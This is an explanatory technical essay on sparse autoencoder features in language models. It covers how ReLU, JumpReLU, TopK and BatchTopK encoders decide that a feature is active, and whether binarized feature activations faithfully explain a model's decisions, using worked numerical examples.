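# Sparse autoencoder features as explanations of model decisions, and what it means for a feature to be active

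## Sparse autoencoders and the claim that an active feature explains a decision

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a short list of active units, called features, drawn from a dictionary of many thousands. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as references to the ocean or the word "cloud". SAEs have become a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that recording each feature as on or off could help to explain a model's decisions. Whether this helps depends on what it means for a feature to be on and on which decision needs explaining.

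### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token at every layer. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the main vector is called the residual stream. In GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, it has 768 numbers per token at each layer. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its own output to it, so the vector at any layer is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all layers so far. The model's next word depends on the final vector.

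The simplest way to read such a vector is one number at a time. Researchers call the individual numbers neurons in parts of the network where a nonlinear function acts on each number separately. Some neurons track a single thing, but many respond to several. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. This is called polysemanticity, and it makes "neuron 512 was active" a poor explanation of a model's decision.

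The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect in a tiny network that had to pass five properties of varying importance through two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Directions that are not at right angles overlap, so one property looks faintly like another. This interference does little harm if the properties are rarely present together. It can also be kept small in high-dimensional spaces, because although only *n* directions in *n* dimensions can be exactly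 perpendicular, the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with *n*.

Under the superposition hypothesis, an activation vector is a weighted sum of many directions, few of them in use at any moment, so researchers should look for directions instead of neurons. This remains a hypothesis for large language models. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its properties, and that methods built on superposition can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition. They also list representations that no single direction describes well.

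### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

Let $h$ be the activation vector of one token at one layer, with $d$ numbers in it. The SAE has two parts. Its encoder turns $h$ into a much longer vector $z$ with one entry per feature, and its decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat h$ of the original:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{out}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i, \qquad h = \hat h + \varepsilon.$$

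$W_{\text{in}}$ is a matrix with one row of weights per feature, and $b_{\text{in}}$ holds one constant per feature. Together they give each feature a score, its pre-activation. ReLU sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged (other types of SAE use a different cutoff). The result is the feature's activation $z_i$, and a feature fires on a token when $z_i$ is not zero. Each feature also has a fixed decoder direction $d_i$, a vector with as many entries as $h$. The reconstruction is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its $z_i$, plus a vector $b_{\text{out}}$ that is the same for every token. The reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ is $h$ minus the reconstruction.

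Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small on average over a large collection of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The first term is the squared length of the error. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes total activation. Penalizing the number of active features would match the goal better, but that penalty has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient-based training could not use it. As Barez and colleagues explain, designers usually fix the length of every $d_i$ at 1. Otherwise the SAE could shrink its activations and lengthen its decoder directions to match, which would lower the penalty without making the activations sparser.

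An invented example with three dimensions and four features shows the arithmetic. Take $h = (1.40, 1.45, 1.10)$ and $b_{\text{out}} = 0$.

| Feature (label) | Encoder row | Constant | Pre-activation | Activation | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | −0.3 | −0.05 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Legal language | (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | −0.3 | −0.55 | 0 | (0, 1, 0) |
| Second person | (0, 0, 1) | −0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | (0, 0, 1) |
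| Insults | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |

Two features are active, and the reconstruction is 2.00 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1.00 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.20, 1.60, 1.00). The error is (0.20, −0.15, 0.10), and its squared length is 0.0725.

The same vector has another decomposition. Activations of 1.40 for cooking, 1.45 for legal language and 1.10 for second person rebuild $h$ exactly, with the insults feature inactive. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the first version has the lower loss (0.3725 against 0.395). With $\lambda = 0.05$, the second does (0.1975 against 0.2225). A real SAE uses a single encoder for the whole training set and does not choose a code for each vector separately, but its codes still depend on $\lambda$. When decoder directions overlap, several sparse combinations can account for the same activation, so which features count as "on" depends partly on how the SAE was trained.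 Barez and colleagues therefore advise researchers to present SAE features as one workable approximate decomposition, without claiming that it is the true one.

In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) describe an SAE with 25,000 features for the eighth layer of GPT-2. About 65 of the features fire on a typical token, and the SAE accounts for 93% of the variance in the activations. They treat the list of active features, together with the decoder, as an explanation of the activation vector in the sense that someone who has both can rebuild the vector to within a known error. They estimate that the list takes about 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for the raw activations at the same precision.

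Features can be discussed one at a time because the decoder adds vectors, so a feature with activation 2.00 contributes the same vector to the reconstruction whatever other features are active. Their paper calls this independent additivity. It applies to the reconstruction, but the later layers of the language model are nonlinear, so the contribution's effect on the model's answer can still depend on everything else in the vector. The remaining 7% of the variance has no features or labels, but it is still present when the model runs normally, and a decision could depend on it.

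### Where the labels come from

Training an SAE produces numbered features without labels such as "insults" or "cooking", so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to. With tens of thousands of features to label, researchers use another language model. They run a large collection of text through the original model and the SAE, and pick out the passages on which a feature activates most strongly. They then give those passages to the labelling model, which writes a short description of what they have in common.

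Gallifant and colleagues took their labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features, and note that these labels are entirely AI-generated. Some fit well. When the group ran photographs of dolphins through a model that accepts images, a common feature at layer 12 had a label about oceanic fauna and their habitats. But at the first layer, one of the two most common features for the same photographs had a label about cooking recipes and server deployment.

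An automatic label is a guess about a feature, based on its strongest firings. An on-or-off record also includes weak firings, which the label may not describe at all.

### The claim, and three things a feature might explain

Gallifant and colleagues used ready-made SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of open language models from Google. For tasks such as detecting toxic comments, they combined each text's token activations into one number per feature and trained a logistic regression on the result. They also tried binarization, which replaces each number with 1 or 0. They write that, besides being efficient, binarization gives a "straightforward notion of 'feature activation'", based on whether a feature "was triggered above zero", and that this could support "potential explanations for model decisions". However, their formula for whole texts sets the cut-off at 1.

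The passage is cautiously worded, and the paper's limitations include the open question of how well SAE features match human concepts. The passage comes from a comparison of classification scores and reports no test of the explanations. It also doesn't specify whether the decisions are those of the language model or of the logistic regression trained on top of it.

Suppose someone posts the comment "You are an idiot and nobody wants you here", and a feature labeled "insults" activates on the word "idiot". That activation might explain any of the following.

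Something in the comment activates the feature. If the feature fires reliably on insults and rarely on anything else, its firing is good evidence that the comment contains an insult, but this alone doesn't explain the model's decision.

**The added classifier's output.** A logistic regression on binarized features computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_i w_i x_i)}},$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the comment is toxic, $x_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is on and 0 otherwise, $w_i$ is the weight that training gave the feature, and $b$ is a constant. Say $b$ is −1.5 and three features are on: insults with a weight of 1.8, social exclusion with 0.9 and second person with 0.3. The sum is 1.5 and $p$ is 0.82. With the insults feature switched off, the sum falls to −0.3 and $p$ to 0.43, below the usual cut-off of one half. For this classifier the feature plainly accounts for the verdict,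 and anyone can check the sum. If training had given it a weight of zero, the same firing would still describe the comment and would explain nothing about the verdict.

Suppose a moderator instead asks Gemma itself whether the comment breaks the rules, and it answers yes. The logistic regression plays no part in this answer. The insults feature may have been active here too, but the later layers might have produced the same answer from the words "nobody wants you here". In that case, removing the feature's contribution would not change the answer, so the feature's activity would not explain Gemma's answer, even though it determined the classifier's.

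Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey draw a related distinction between reading a feature as an effect of the input, by looking at what makes it fire, and reading it as a cause of the output, by changing it and observing what follows. The added classifier is a separate case, because the analyst built it and the language model runs without it. These cases are easy to confuse, especially when the classifier predicts the language model's own behaviour. Gallifant and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether the 9-billion-parameter Gemma would answer questions correctly. Features from the 2-billion-parameter model worked nearly as well as the larger model's own, even though the smaller model's activations played no part in producing those answers.

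### Plausible and faithful explanations

Most readers would immediately accept the explanation "The comment was flagged because the insults feature was on." In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this quality plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people, and distinguish it from faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led to the model's output. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason for it. If the reason is convincing but has little to do with how the program reached its prediction, the judge may be worse off than with no reason at all.

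They conclude that people cannot certify an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it, since that would require already knowing how the model works, and anyone who knew that would not need the explanation. Agreement with human-provided correct answers does not establish faithfulness either, because an explanation should account for the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. They also say that claims of inherent interpretability should be tested like any others.

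The added classifier's arithmetic is exact, so a list of its weights and active SAE features is faithful to it. The readable version replaces feature numbers with labels. If the feature labeled "insults" also fires on blunt film reviews, the sentence the moderator reads is wrong even though the classifier's arithmetic is right.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that can vary across tasks and kinds of input. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) is stricter about explanations that claim to be mechanistic, requiring them to trace a step-by-step causal chain inside the network rather than only a statistical correlation. An active feature could meet the looser standard on some task and still fall well short of the stricter one.

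### What each kind of test can show

Input tests check how well a feature's firing matches the presence of a concept in the text. They measure precision, the share of firings where the concept is present, and sensitivity, the share of texts containing the concept on which the feature fires. Good results support reading the feature as a description of the text, but they cannot show that any later layer uses the feature.

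In a prediction test, an analyst trains a classifier on the features and measures its accuracy. A high score shows that the features carry information about the target, but not that the language model uses that information, even when the target is the model's own answer.

Replacement tests substitute the reconstruction $\hat h$ for $h$ and let the rest of the language model run. If the model's behaviour barely changes, the features together preserve most of what the later layers use, while a large change means that the error $\varepsilon$ contained something important. Because the test evaluates the whole dictionary, any particular feature can be irrelevant to the decision even when the overall score is good.

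Only an intervention can directly test whether one feature contributed to the language model's answer. The analyst removes the feature's contribution (ablation) or adds more of it (steering) and observes the output. Barez and colleagues list three things to check: whether the behaviour weakens without the feature (necessity), whether the feature can produce the behaviour alone (sufficiency), and whether the change is confined to that behaviour (specificity). They also recommend ablating random components of the same size for comparison, since damage to almost any part of a network may change its output somewhat. If Gemma still flags the comment after the insults feature is removed, the feature may have played no part, or other features may carry the same information and be enough without it.

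## What zero means in different sparse autoencoders

Gallifant and colleagues count a feature as on if it "was triggered above zero", but what that means depends on the SAE. The encoder's score for a feature, called its pre-activation, is hardly ever exactly zero. The zeros appear when the SAE discards some of the scores, and SAEs differ in how they do this. Among the public SAEs that Cho, Wu and colleagues examined in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), those for GPT-2 use ReLU, those for the Gemma models use JumpReLU and those for Meta's Llama 3.1 use TopK.

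The pre-activation of feature $i$ is $\pi_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$, where $w_i$ is the feature's row of encoder weights and $b_i$ is a constant, usually called the encoder bias. For example, four features might have pre-activations of 0.05, 0.4, 0.9 and 2.1 on some token.

### ReLU encoders and shrinkage

Under ReLU, $z_i = \max(0, \pi_i)$, so all four features are active. A non-zero output means only that $w_i \cdot h$ exceeds $-b_i$, so a score of 0.05 makes a feature active just as a score of 2.1 does.

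Small positive scores are often false alarms. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes a feature whose score is high when its property is present and low, but not always negative, when the property is absent. ReLU keeps the low scores that are positive, so the feature is sometimes active when its property is absent. Training can remove these false alarms by lowering the bias, but this subtracts the same amount from every score. In the example, lowering it by 0.5 turns off the two weakest features but also cuts 0.9 to 0.4 and 2.1 to 1.6, so the SAE underestimates the features that should stay active.

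The L1 penalty, the term $\lambda \sum_i |z_i|$ in the training loss, has a similar effect, known as shrinkage. Take an activation vector that consists of a single decoder direction of length 1, multiplied by a strength $a$. If the SAE gives this feature the activation $z$, the loss is

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z,$$

which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is less than $\lambda/2$. With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the best activation is 0.5, although an activation of 1 would rebuild the vector perfectly. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, use this case to explain the problem. The same formula shows that the penalty also moves the line between on and off, because it turns off a feature that is really there at a strength of 0.4.

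They found the same bias in SAEs trained on small language models. They calculated how much each SAE's reconstructions needed rescaling to match the original activations as closely as possible. ReLU reconstructions were too small, and increasingly so as $\lambda$ rose. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) kept the decoder and the set of active features fixed, then searched for the activation values that gave the best reconstruction. For ReLU SAEs, these values were higher on average than the encoder's. This shrinkage leaves an active feature's value above zero but can push it below a cut-off set higher than zero.

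### Gated and JumpReLU encoders

A ReLU encoder uses one number both to decide whether a feature is present and to estimate how strong it is. The Gated SAE, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues introduced, separates these jobs. Writing $\tilde h$ for the activation vector minus the decoder's constant vector, its encoder is

$$z_i = \mathbf{1}[\,w_i \cdot \tilde h + g_i > 0\,] \times \max(0,\; e^{r_i} w_i \cdot \tilde h + m_i).$$

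The first factor, the gate, is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The second factor is the strength, with its own scale $e^{r_i}$ and constant $m_i$. The sparsity penalty applies to the gate's score but not to the strength, which removes the cause of shrinkage. A non-zero output means the gate is 1 and the estimated strength is positive.

Both factors use the same weights $w_i$, so they reduce to a single score with a threshold. Multiplying the gate's condition by $e^{r_i}$ and adding $m_i$ to both sides gives

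$$e^{r_i} w_i \cdot \tilde h + m_i > \theta_i, \qquad \theta_i = m_i - e^{r_i} g_i.$$

If $\theta_i$ is positive, the feature fires when its strength score exceeds $\theta_i$, and the score then passes through unchanged.

The JumpReLU encoder builds in this rule directly, with a learned encoder threshold for each feature:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} \pi_i & \text{if } \pi_i > \theta_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

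In a JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 0.5 for all four features, the scores of 0.05 and 0.4 become zero, while 0.9 and 2.1 are unchanged. No feature can have an activation of 0.3 at this threshold. An activation above zero means that the score was above the feature's own threshold. Thresholds differ between features, so a score of 0.9 can turn one feature on and leave another off. This matters for Gallifant and colleagues' proposal because Gemma Scope, the main public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models they studied, uses JumpReLU.

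Training sets the threshold by weighing accuracy against sparsity. JumpReLU SAEs pay a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each active feature, whatever its strength. Raising $\theta_i$ slightly turns the feature off on tokens where its score was just above the threshold, which saves $\lambda$ on each of them but makes the reconstruction worse. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that the average loss changes with the threshold at the rate

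$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid \pi_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\, p_i(\theta_i).$$

Here $I_i$ is the reduction in squared error from using the feature when its score is at the threshold, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of scores there. The threshold settles where the average reduction equals $\lambda$. In the simplest case, where a direction of length 1 accounts exactly for its part of the vector and overlaps with nothing else, dropping an activation of size $\theta$ adds $\theta^2$ to the squared error. The threshold is then $\sqrt{\lambda}$, so $\lambda = 0.25$ gives the example's threshold of 0.5. Keeping a score of 0.4 would have improved the reconstruction, but by less than the penalty for using the feature.

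Developers often choose the number of active features first and let training find thresholds to match. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained JumpReLU SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models toward targets of 80 or 160 active features per token. For the same text and language model, a feature may be off in the SAE with a target of 80 but on in the one with a target of 160.

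### TopK and BatchTopK encoders

A TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest scores on each token and sets the rest to zero. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) writes this as a threshold $\tau_k$ equal to the $k$-th largest score on that token:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} \pi_i & \text{if } \pi_i \ge \tau_k(\pi),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold now depends on all the other features. The table shows the four scores under each rule, and again under TopK with the strongest feature deleted from the dictionary.

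| Pre-activation | ReLU | JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | TopK, k = 1 | TopK, k = 1, strongest feature deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | deleted |

A non-zero output in a TopK SAE means that the feature is among the $k$ highest-scoring features on that token, so an "insults" feature could be off on an insulting word because $k$ other features scored higher. In the last column, the feature with a score of 0.9 fires, although its score and the activation vector are unchanged. Under ReLU or JumpReLU, deleting one feature from a trained SAE cannot turn another on or off.

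The rule can also turn on features with very low scores, such as the feature at 0.05 when $k = 4$. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation, since TopK makes every token use exactly $k$ features even if fewer would do. In principle, one of the $k$ largest scores could be negative, so their code also applies a ReLU. They report, though, that the largest scores are almost always positive for reasonable values of $k$.

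*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes adding random noise to the scores during training, before the SAE selects its features. JumpReLU SAEs, which use learned thresholds, ended up with only 122 and 203 active features at the two highest noise levels instead of the target of 256, because the noise pushed scores below the thresholds faster than training could lower them. TopK SAEs select a fixed number of features by ranking their scores, so noise could only change which features were active.

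Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed the fixed number of active features per token. During training, BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest scores across a batch of $n$ tokens, so some tokens get more than $k$ active features and others fewer. In one of their SAEs, the number per token ranged from one to more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few active features were start-of-text markers, whose activations carry little information.

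Whether a feature fires during training now depends on which other tokens are in the batch. Suppose $k = 1$ and the batch contains the token from the example and one other token, whose highest score is 0.6. The SAE keeps the two largest scores in the batch, 2.1 and 0.9, so the example token has two active features and the other token has none. If the other token's highest score is instead 1.5, the SAE keeps 2.1 and 1.5, and the feature at 0.9 is off.

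To remove this dependence after training, Bussmann and colleagues record the smallest positive activation that survives in each of a number of batches and use the average as one threshold for all features:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{batches}}\big[\min\{z_{ij} : z_{ij} > 0\}\big].$$

The two invented batches have minimums of 0.9 and 1.5, so $\theta$ is their mean, 1.2. With this fixed threshold, the feature at 0.9 is off on this token whatever the batch. The thresholded form and the training rule can therefore disagree about a particular token, although *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls them equivalent. A non-zero output from a trained BatchTopK SAE means that the feature's score exceeds a threshold shared by the whole dictionary.

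Researchers sometimes make a similar switch with TopK SAEs. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports training a TopK SAE with $k = 64$ on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4o, then replacing the ranking with a fixed threshold so that each feature could be computed without the others. However, Gao and colleagues found that a fixed threshold matched TopK's reconstructions only when it left no more features active than in training. Cho and colleagues searched the Llama SAEs for features that respond to a single word and found almost none when they looked at activations, which they say were altered by the conversion from TopK to JumpReLU. They did find such features when they looked at decoder directions instead. They also report differences in causal effects between SAE families for the same model. Interpreting a record of which features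 were active therefore requires knowing both the rule that produced the record and the rule used in training.

### Why zero survives rescaling and a cut-off of 1 does not

A feature contributes the vector $z_i d_i$ to the reconstruction. For any positive number $c$,

$$(c\,z_i)\left(\frac{d_i}{c}\right) = z_i d_i,$$

so multiplying the activation by $c$ and dividing the decoder direction by $c$ changes nothing in the reconstruction. In a ReLU SAE, multiplying the feature's encoder weights and bias by $c$ produces the larger activation. In a JumpReLU SAE the threshold needs multiplying too. The feature then fires on exactly the same tokens as before, because $c\pi_i > c\theta_i$ holds whenever $\pi_i > \theta_i$ does, and only then.

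If the analyst instead chooses a cut-off afterwards, rescaling a feature can change whether it counts as active. For example, with $c = 2$, the feature with an activation of 0.9 and a decoder direction of length 1 becomes one with an activation of 1.8 and a direction of length 0.5. Both versions reconstruct the same vector, but a cut-off of 1, the level in Gallifant and colleagues' formula for whole texts, counts the feature as off in the first version and on in the second.

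The usual practice of fixing every decoder direction at length 1 removes this freedom. *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents a collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1, did so after each training step. Some training methods don't need this constraint. A penalty on the number of active features is the same at every scale, and *Jumping Ahead* describes a variant of the L1 penalty that multiplies each activation by the length of its direction, so the lengths no longer affect the loss. For such SAEs, an analyst can set a meaningful cut-off on $z_i \lVert d_i \rVert$, the length of the vector that the feature adds. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) trains SAEs whose activations can only be 0 or 1.

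Even with fixed directions, an activation of 1 means different things in different SAEs. Gao and colleagues rescale each activation vector to length 1 before encoding it. If the decoder directions also have length 1, a feature with an activation of 1 adds a vector as long as the input. In an SAE that receives vectors of length 100, the same activation adds a vector one hundredth as long as the input.

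The argument needs a qualification for TopK SAEs, where whether a feature is zero depends on how the developers fixed its scale relative to the other features. Rescaling an activation after the SAE has selected its features leaves the zeros in place, but rescaling one feature's encoder changes its rank. Multiplying the score of 0.9 by 3 gives 2.7, which beats 2.1. The feature now fires in place of the other, although dividing its decoder direction by 3 would keep its own contribution at 0.9. Relative scale also matters in a finished BatchTopK SAE, because rescaling a feature's encoder can move its score across the common threshold.

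### How training decides where zero falls

Surviving a change of units does not make zero a fact about the language model. A feature fires when $w_i \cdot h + b_i > \theta_i$, which is the same as

$$w_i \cdot h > \theta_i - b_i.$$

The boundary depends on the threshold minus the bias, and training adjusts both. A feature with a threshold of 0.5 and no bias fires on the same tokens as one with the same weights, a threshold of 0.2 and a bias of −0.3, so published thresholds are hard to compare on their own.

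*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compares BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs trained to have different average numbers of active features. As that number rose, the BatchTopK threshold fell, as expected if more features are to fire, but the JumpReLU thresholds rose. Encoder biases rose in both kinds of SAE, and the paper suggests that the higher JumpReLU thresholds may simply offset them. Besides shifting the threshold, a badly chosen sparsity level can lead an SAE to learn the wrong features.

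Choosing $k$ for a TopK SAE also amounts to setting a penalty. *Priors in Time* (2025) rewrites the TopK and BatchTopK constraints as penalties with a multiplier, similar to $\lambda$ in the L1 loss. TopK has a separate multiplier for each token, whereas BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. A weak feature in a TopK SAE can therefore fire on a simple token but not on a complicated one, even if its score is the same on both.

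In *Jumping Ahead*, five human raters judged features from Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs without knowing which kind each came from, and found them about equally interpretable. This suggests that a feature may have a clear label even if the boundary between active and inactive is arbitrary.

### One-pass encoding and the best sparse code

Even if the decoder contains the right directions, the encoder may select the wrong ones. Sparse coding, the older method that SAEs approximate, searches for the best combination of directions separately for each input. An SAE uses the same encoder for every input, which is much faster but less exact. The difference in quality between the encoder's combination and the best one is called the amortisation gap.

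An invented example with five features in four dimensions shows the problem. Features A, B, C and D have the directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), and feature E has (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Each input contains at most two features. The vector (1.2, 1, 0, 0) can then only be A at 1.2 and B at 1, and a search over all pairs would find this.

If the encoder uses the same directions as its weights, with no biases, the scores are 1.2 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C and D, and 1.1 for E. A ReLU encoder turns on A, B and E, although E is absent. TopK with $k = 2$ does worse because it keeps A and E and turns off B, which is present.

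Better weights cannot fully fix the ReLU encoder. If E's score must never become positive on A, B, C or D alone, however strong they are, then none of E's four weights can be positive. But E's direction has only positive entries, so with those weights, adding E could never raise E's score. The encoder must therefore either fail to detect E or sometimes give it a positive score when it is absent. A learned threshold for E does not help, because it only shifts the boundary.

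*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves a general result of this kind. It assumes $N$ possible sources, of which at most $K$ are active at once, with $K$ at least 2. A linear map compresses them into $M$ dimensions, where $M$ is smaller than $N$ but at least about $K \log(N/K)$. The map must also roughly preserve the lengths of sparse combinations (the restricted isometry property). Under these conditions the correct sparse code is recoverable in principle, but an encoder made of one linear step and a simple nonlinearity must have a non-zero amortisation gap. Its $N$ scores are all linear functions of the same $M$ numbers, so they cannot vary independently enough to match every possible code.

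The theorem is about all sparse combinations at once, and it gives no estimate of how often an SAE makes mistakes on ordinary text. It also assumes that a true sparse code exists. O'Neill and colleagues note that it does not contradict earlier proofs that ReLU autoencoders can recover codes under narrower conditions. They also ran experiments with known codes, using 16 sources in 8 dimensions with 3 active at a time. Encoders with extra layers recovered the codes much more accurately for little additional computation, which suggests that the gap matters in practice. On GPT-2 activations, where no true code is available, they report that more complex encoders gave more interpretable features.

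This adds a source of error to an on-or-off record that cannot be found by examining the decoder. If the insults feature is off, the property may be absent, or the encoder may have missed it even though the dictionary contained the right direction.

### The geometry each encoder assumes

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) defines a feature's receptive field as the set of activation vectors on which the feature is above zero. For the feature to match a concept, this set must have the same shape as the set of vectors where the concept is present. The encoder's rule limits which shapes are possible.

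For ReLU and JumpReLU, the receptive field is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. These encoders can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates it from everything else. For example, if a model represents neutral comments, mild criticism and insults at strengths of 0, 1 and 3 along one direction, any half-space that contains mild criticism but not neutral comments also contains insults. A feature can therefore isolate insults but not mild criticism, however carefully its threshold is trained.

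In a TopK autoencoder whose encoder has no biases, doubling an activation vector doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so which features fire depends only on the vector's direction. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that TopK can separate concepts that differ in angle, even when no flat boundary can separate them. But fixing $k$ means assuming that every concept needs the same number of features. Some concepts may vary along only one dimension, while others, such as days of the week, seem to occupy at least two.

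They tested both predictions on artificial data with clusters standing in for concepts. They scored features by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity and equals 1 only when both are perfect. In two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, and at most 0.5 on one that no line could. TopK did fairly poorly on both. In another test, five clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of the variation in a cluster only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU adjusted the number of active features from cluster to cluster.

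The same group designed an alternative, SpaDE, which scores a feature by the distance between the activation vector and a learned reference point. A non-zero output means the vector is close to this point compared with the other reference points. SpaDE scored 1 on both two-dimensional clusters and also had the most specific features on activations from an image model. Its success on the artificial data is not surprising, because it was built to handle the two properties that data tested, and Hindupur and colleagues do not claim it is the best SAE in general. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) draws a similar distinction between dictionaries that treat concepts as directions and those that treat them as points. In a dictionary of points, the reconstruction is a weighted average, so an activation is more like a share of the total than a strength.

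The concepts in Hindupur and colleagues' experiments were all mutually exclusive, but a single comment can contain an insult, a legal threat and a question. Hindupur and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has a complete account of how language models arrange concepts. Without one, an analyst cannot tell in advance which encoder's boundary, if any, will match the concept named in a feature's label.

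## Turning token activations into a yes-or-no feature of a text

An encoder's rule determines whether a feature is active on one token, but a moderator judges a whole comment. With 16,384 features, a 50-token comment produces 819,200 activations, most of them zero, and longer comments produce more. Because a logistic regression takes the same number of inputs for every text, analysts pool each feature's activations, combining them over all tokens into one number. They may then binarize this number by applying a cut-off.

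Using the activations at a single token would avoid pooling. Gallifant and colleagues do this in one of their baseline classifiers, which uses the language model's raw activations at the last token. Those activations can carry information about earlier words. But a feature that fires on "idiot" may be inactive by the end of the comment, so an analyst who looked only at the last token would miss it.

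### Sum, maximum, mean and top-N

Let $z_t$ be a feature's activation at token $t$ of a text with $T$ tokens. The three simplest pooling rules are

$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t, \qquad M = \max_t z_t, \qquad A = \frac{S}{T}.$$

Three invented comments show how the sum, maximum and mean differ.

| Comment | Length | Firings | Sum | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 tokens | four at 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
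| B | 20 tokens | one at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| C | 200 tokens | one at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0045 |

The sum ranks A above B because weak firings add up, while the maximum ranks B above A. The mean is ten times lower for C than for B, although both contain the same single firing. The mean is therefore a poor fit for insults, since a single insult counts however long the comment is. It suits properties that run through a whole text, such as legal style.

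The maximum has an advantage for explanations because it comes from a particular token, which the analyst can show to the reader. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that plots a feature's activation against a classifier's predicted probabilities, using the maximum when several tokens in a text activate the feature. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses maximum activations in classifiers that detect AI-written text.

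Averaging can also happen before encoding. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, look for kinds of words that one language model predicts better than another. When a word has several tokens, they average the tokens' vectors and encode the average. This can give a different result from encoding each token first. With ReLU, if a feature's pre-activations on two tokens are 0.9 and −1.1, the average is −0.1 and the feature is off. Encoding the tokens separately gives activations of 0.9 and 0, so the feature is active on the first token.

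Gallifant and colleagues test the sum and a variant called top-N, which keeps the *N* largest activations on each token and sets the others to zero before summing over tokens. They try *N* = 20 and *N* = 50, using SAEs with about 100 active features per token, so top-20 discards around four fifths of those features on a typical token. A feature has a nonzero sum under top-20 only if it was among the 20 strongest on at least one token. As with the TopK encoder, whether a feature counts as active therefore depends on how strongly other features activate. Gallifant and colleagues call top-N "token level max pooling" and their default "no max pooling", but neither setting takes a feature's maximum over the tokens of a text.

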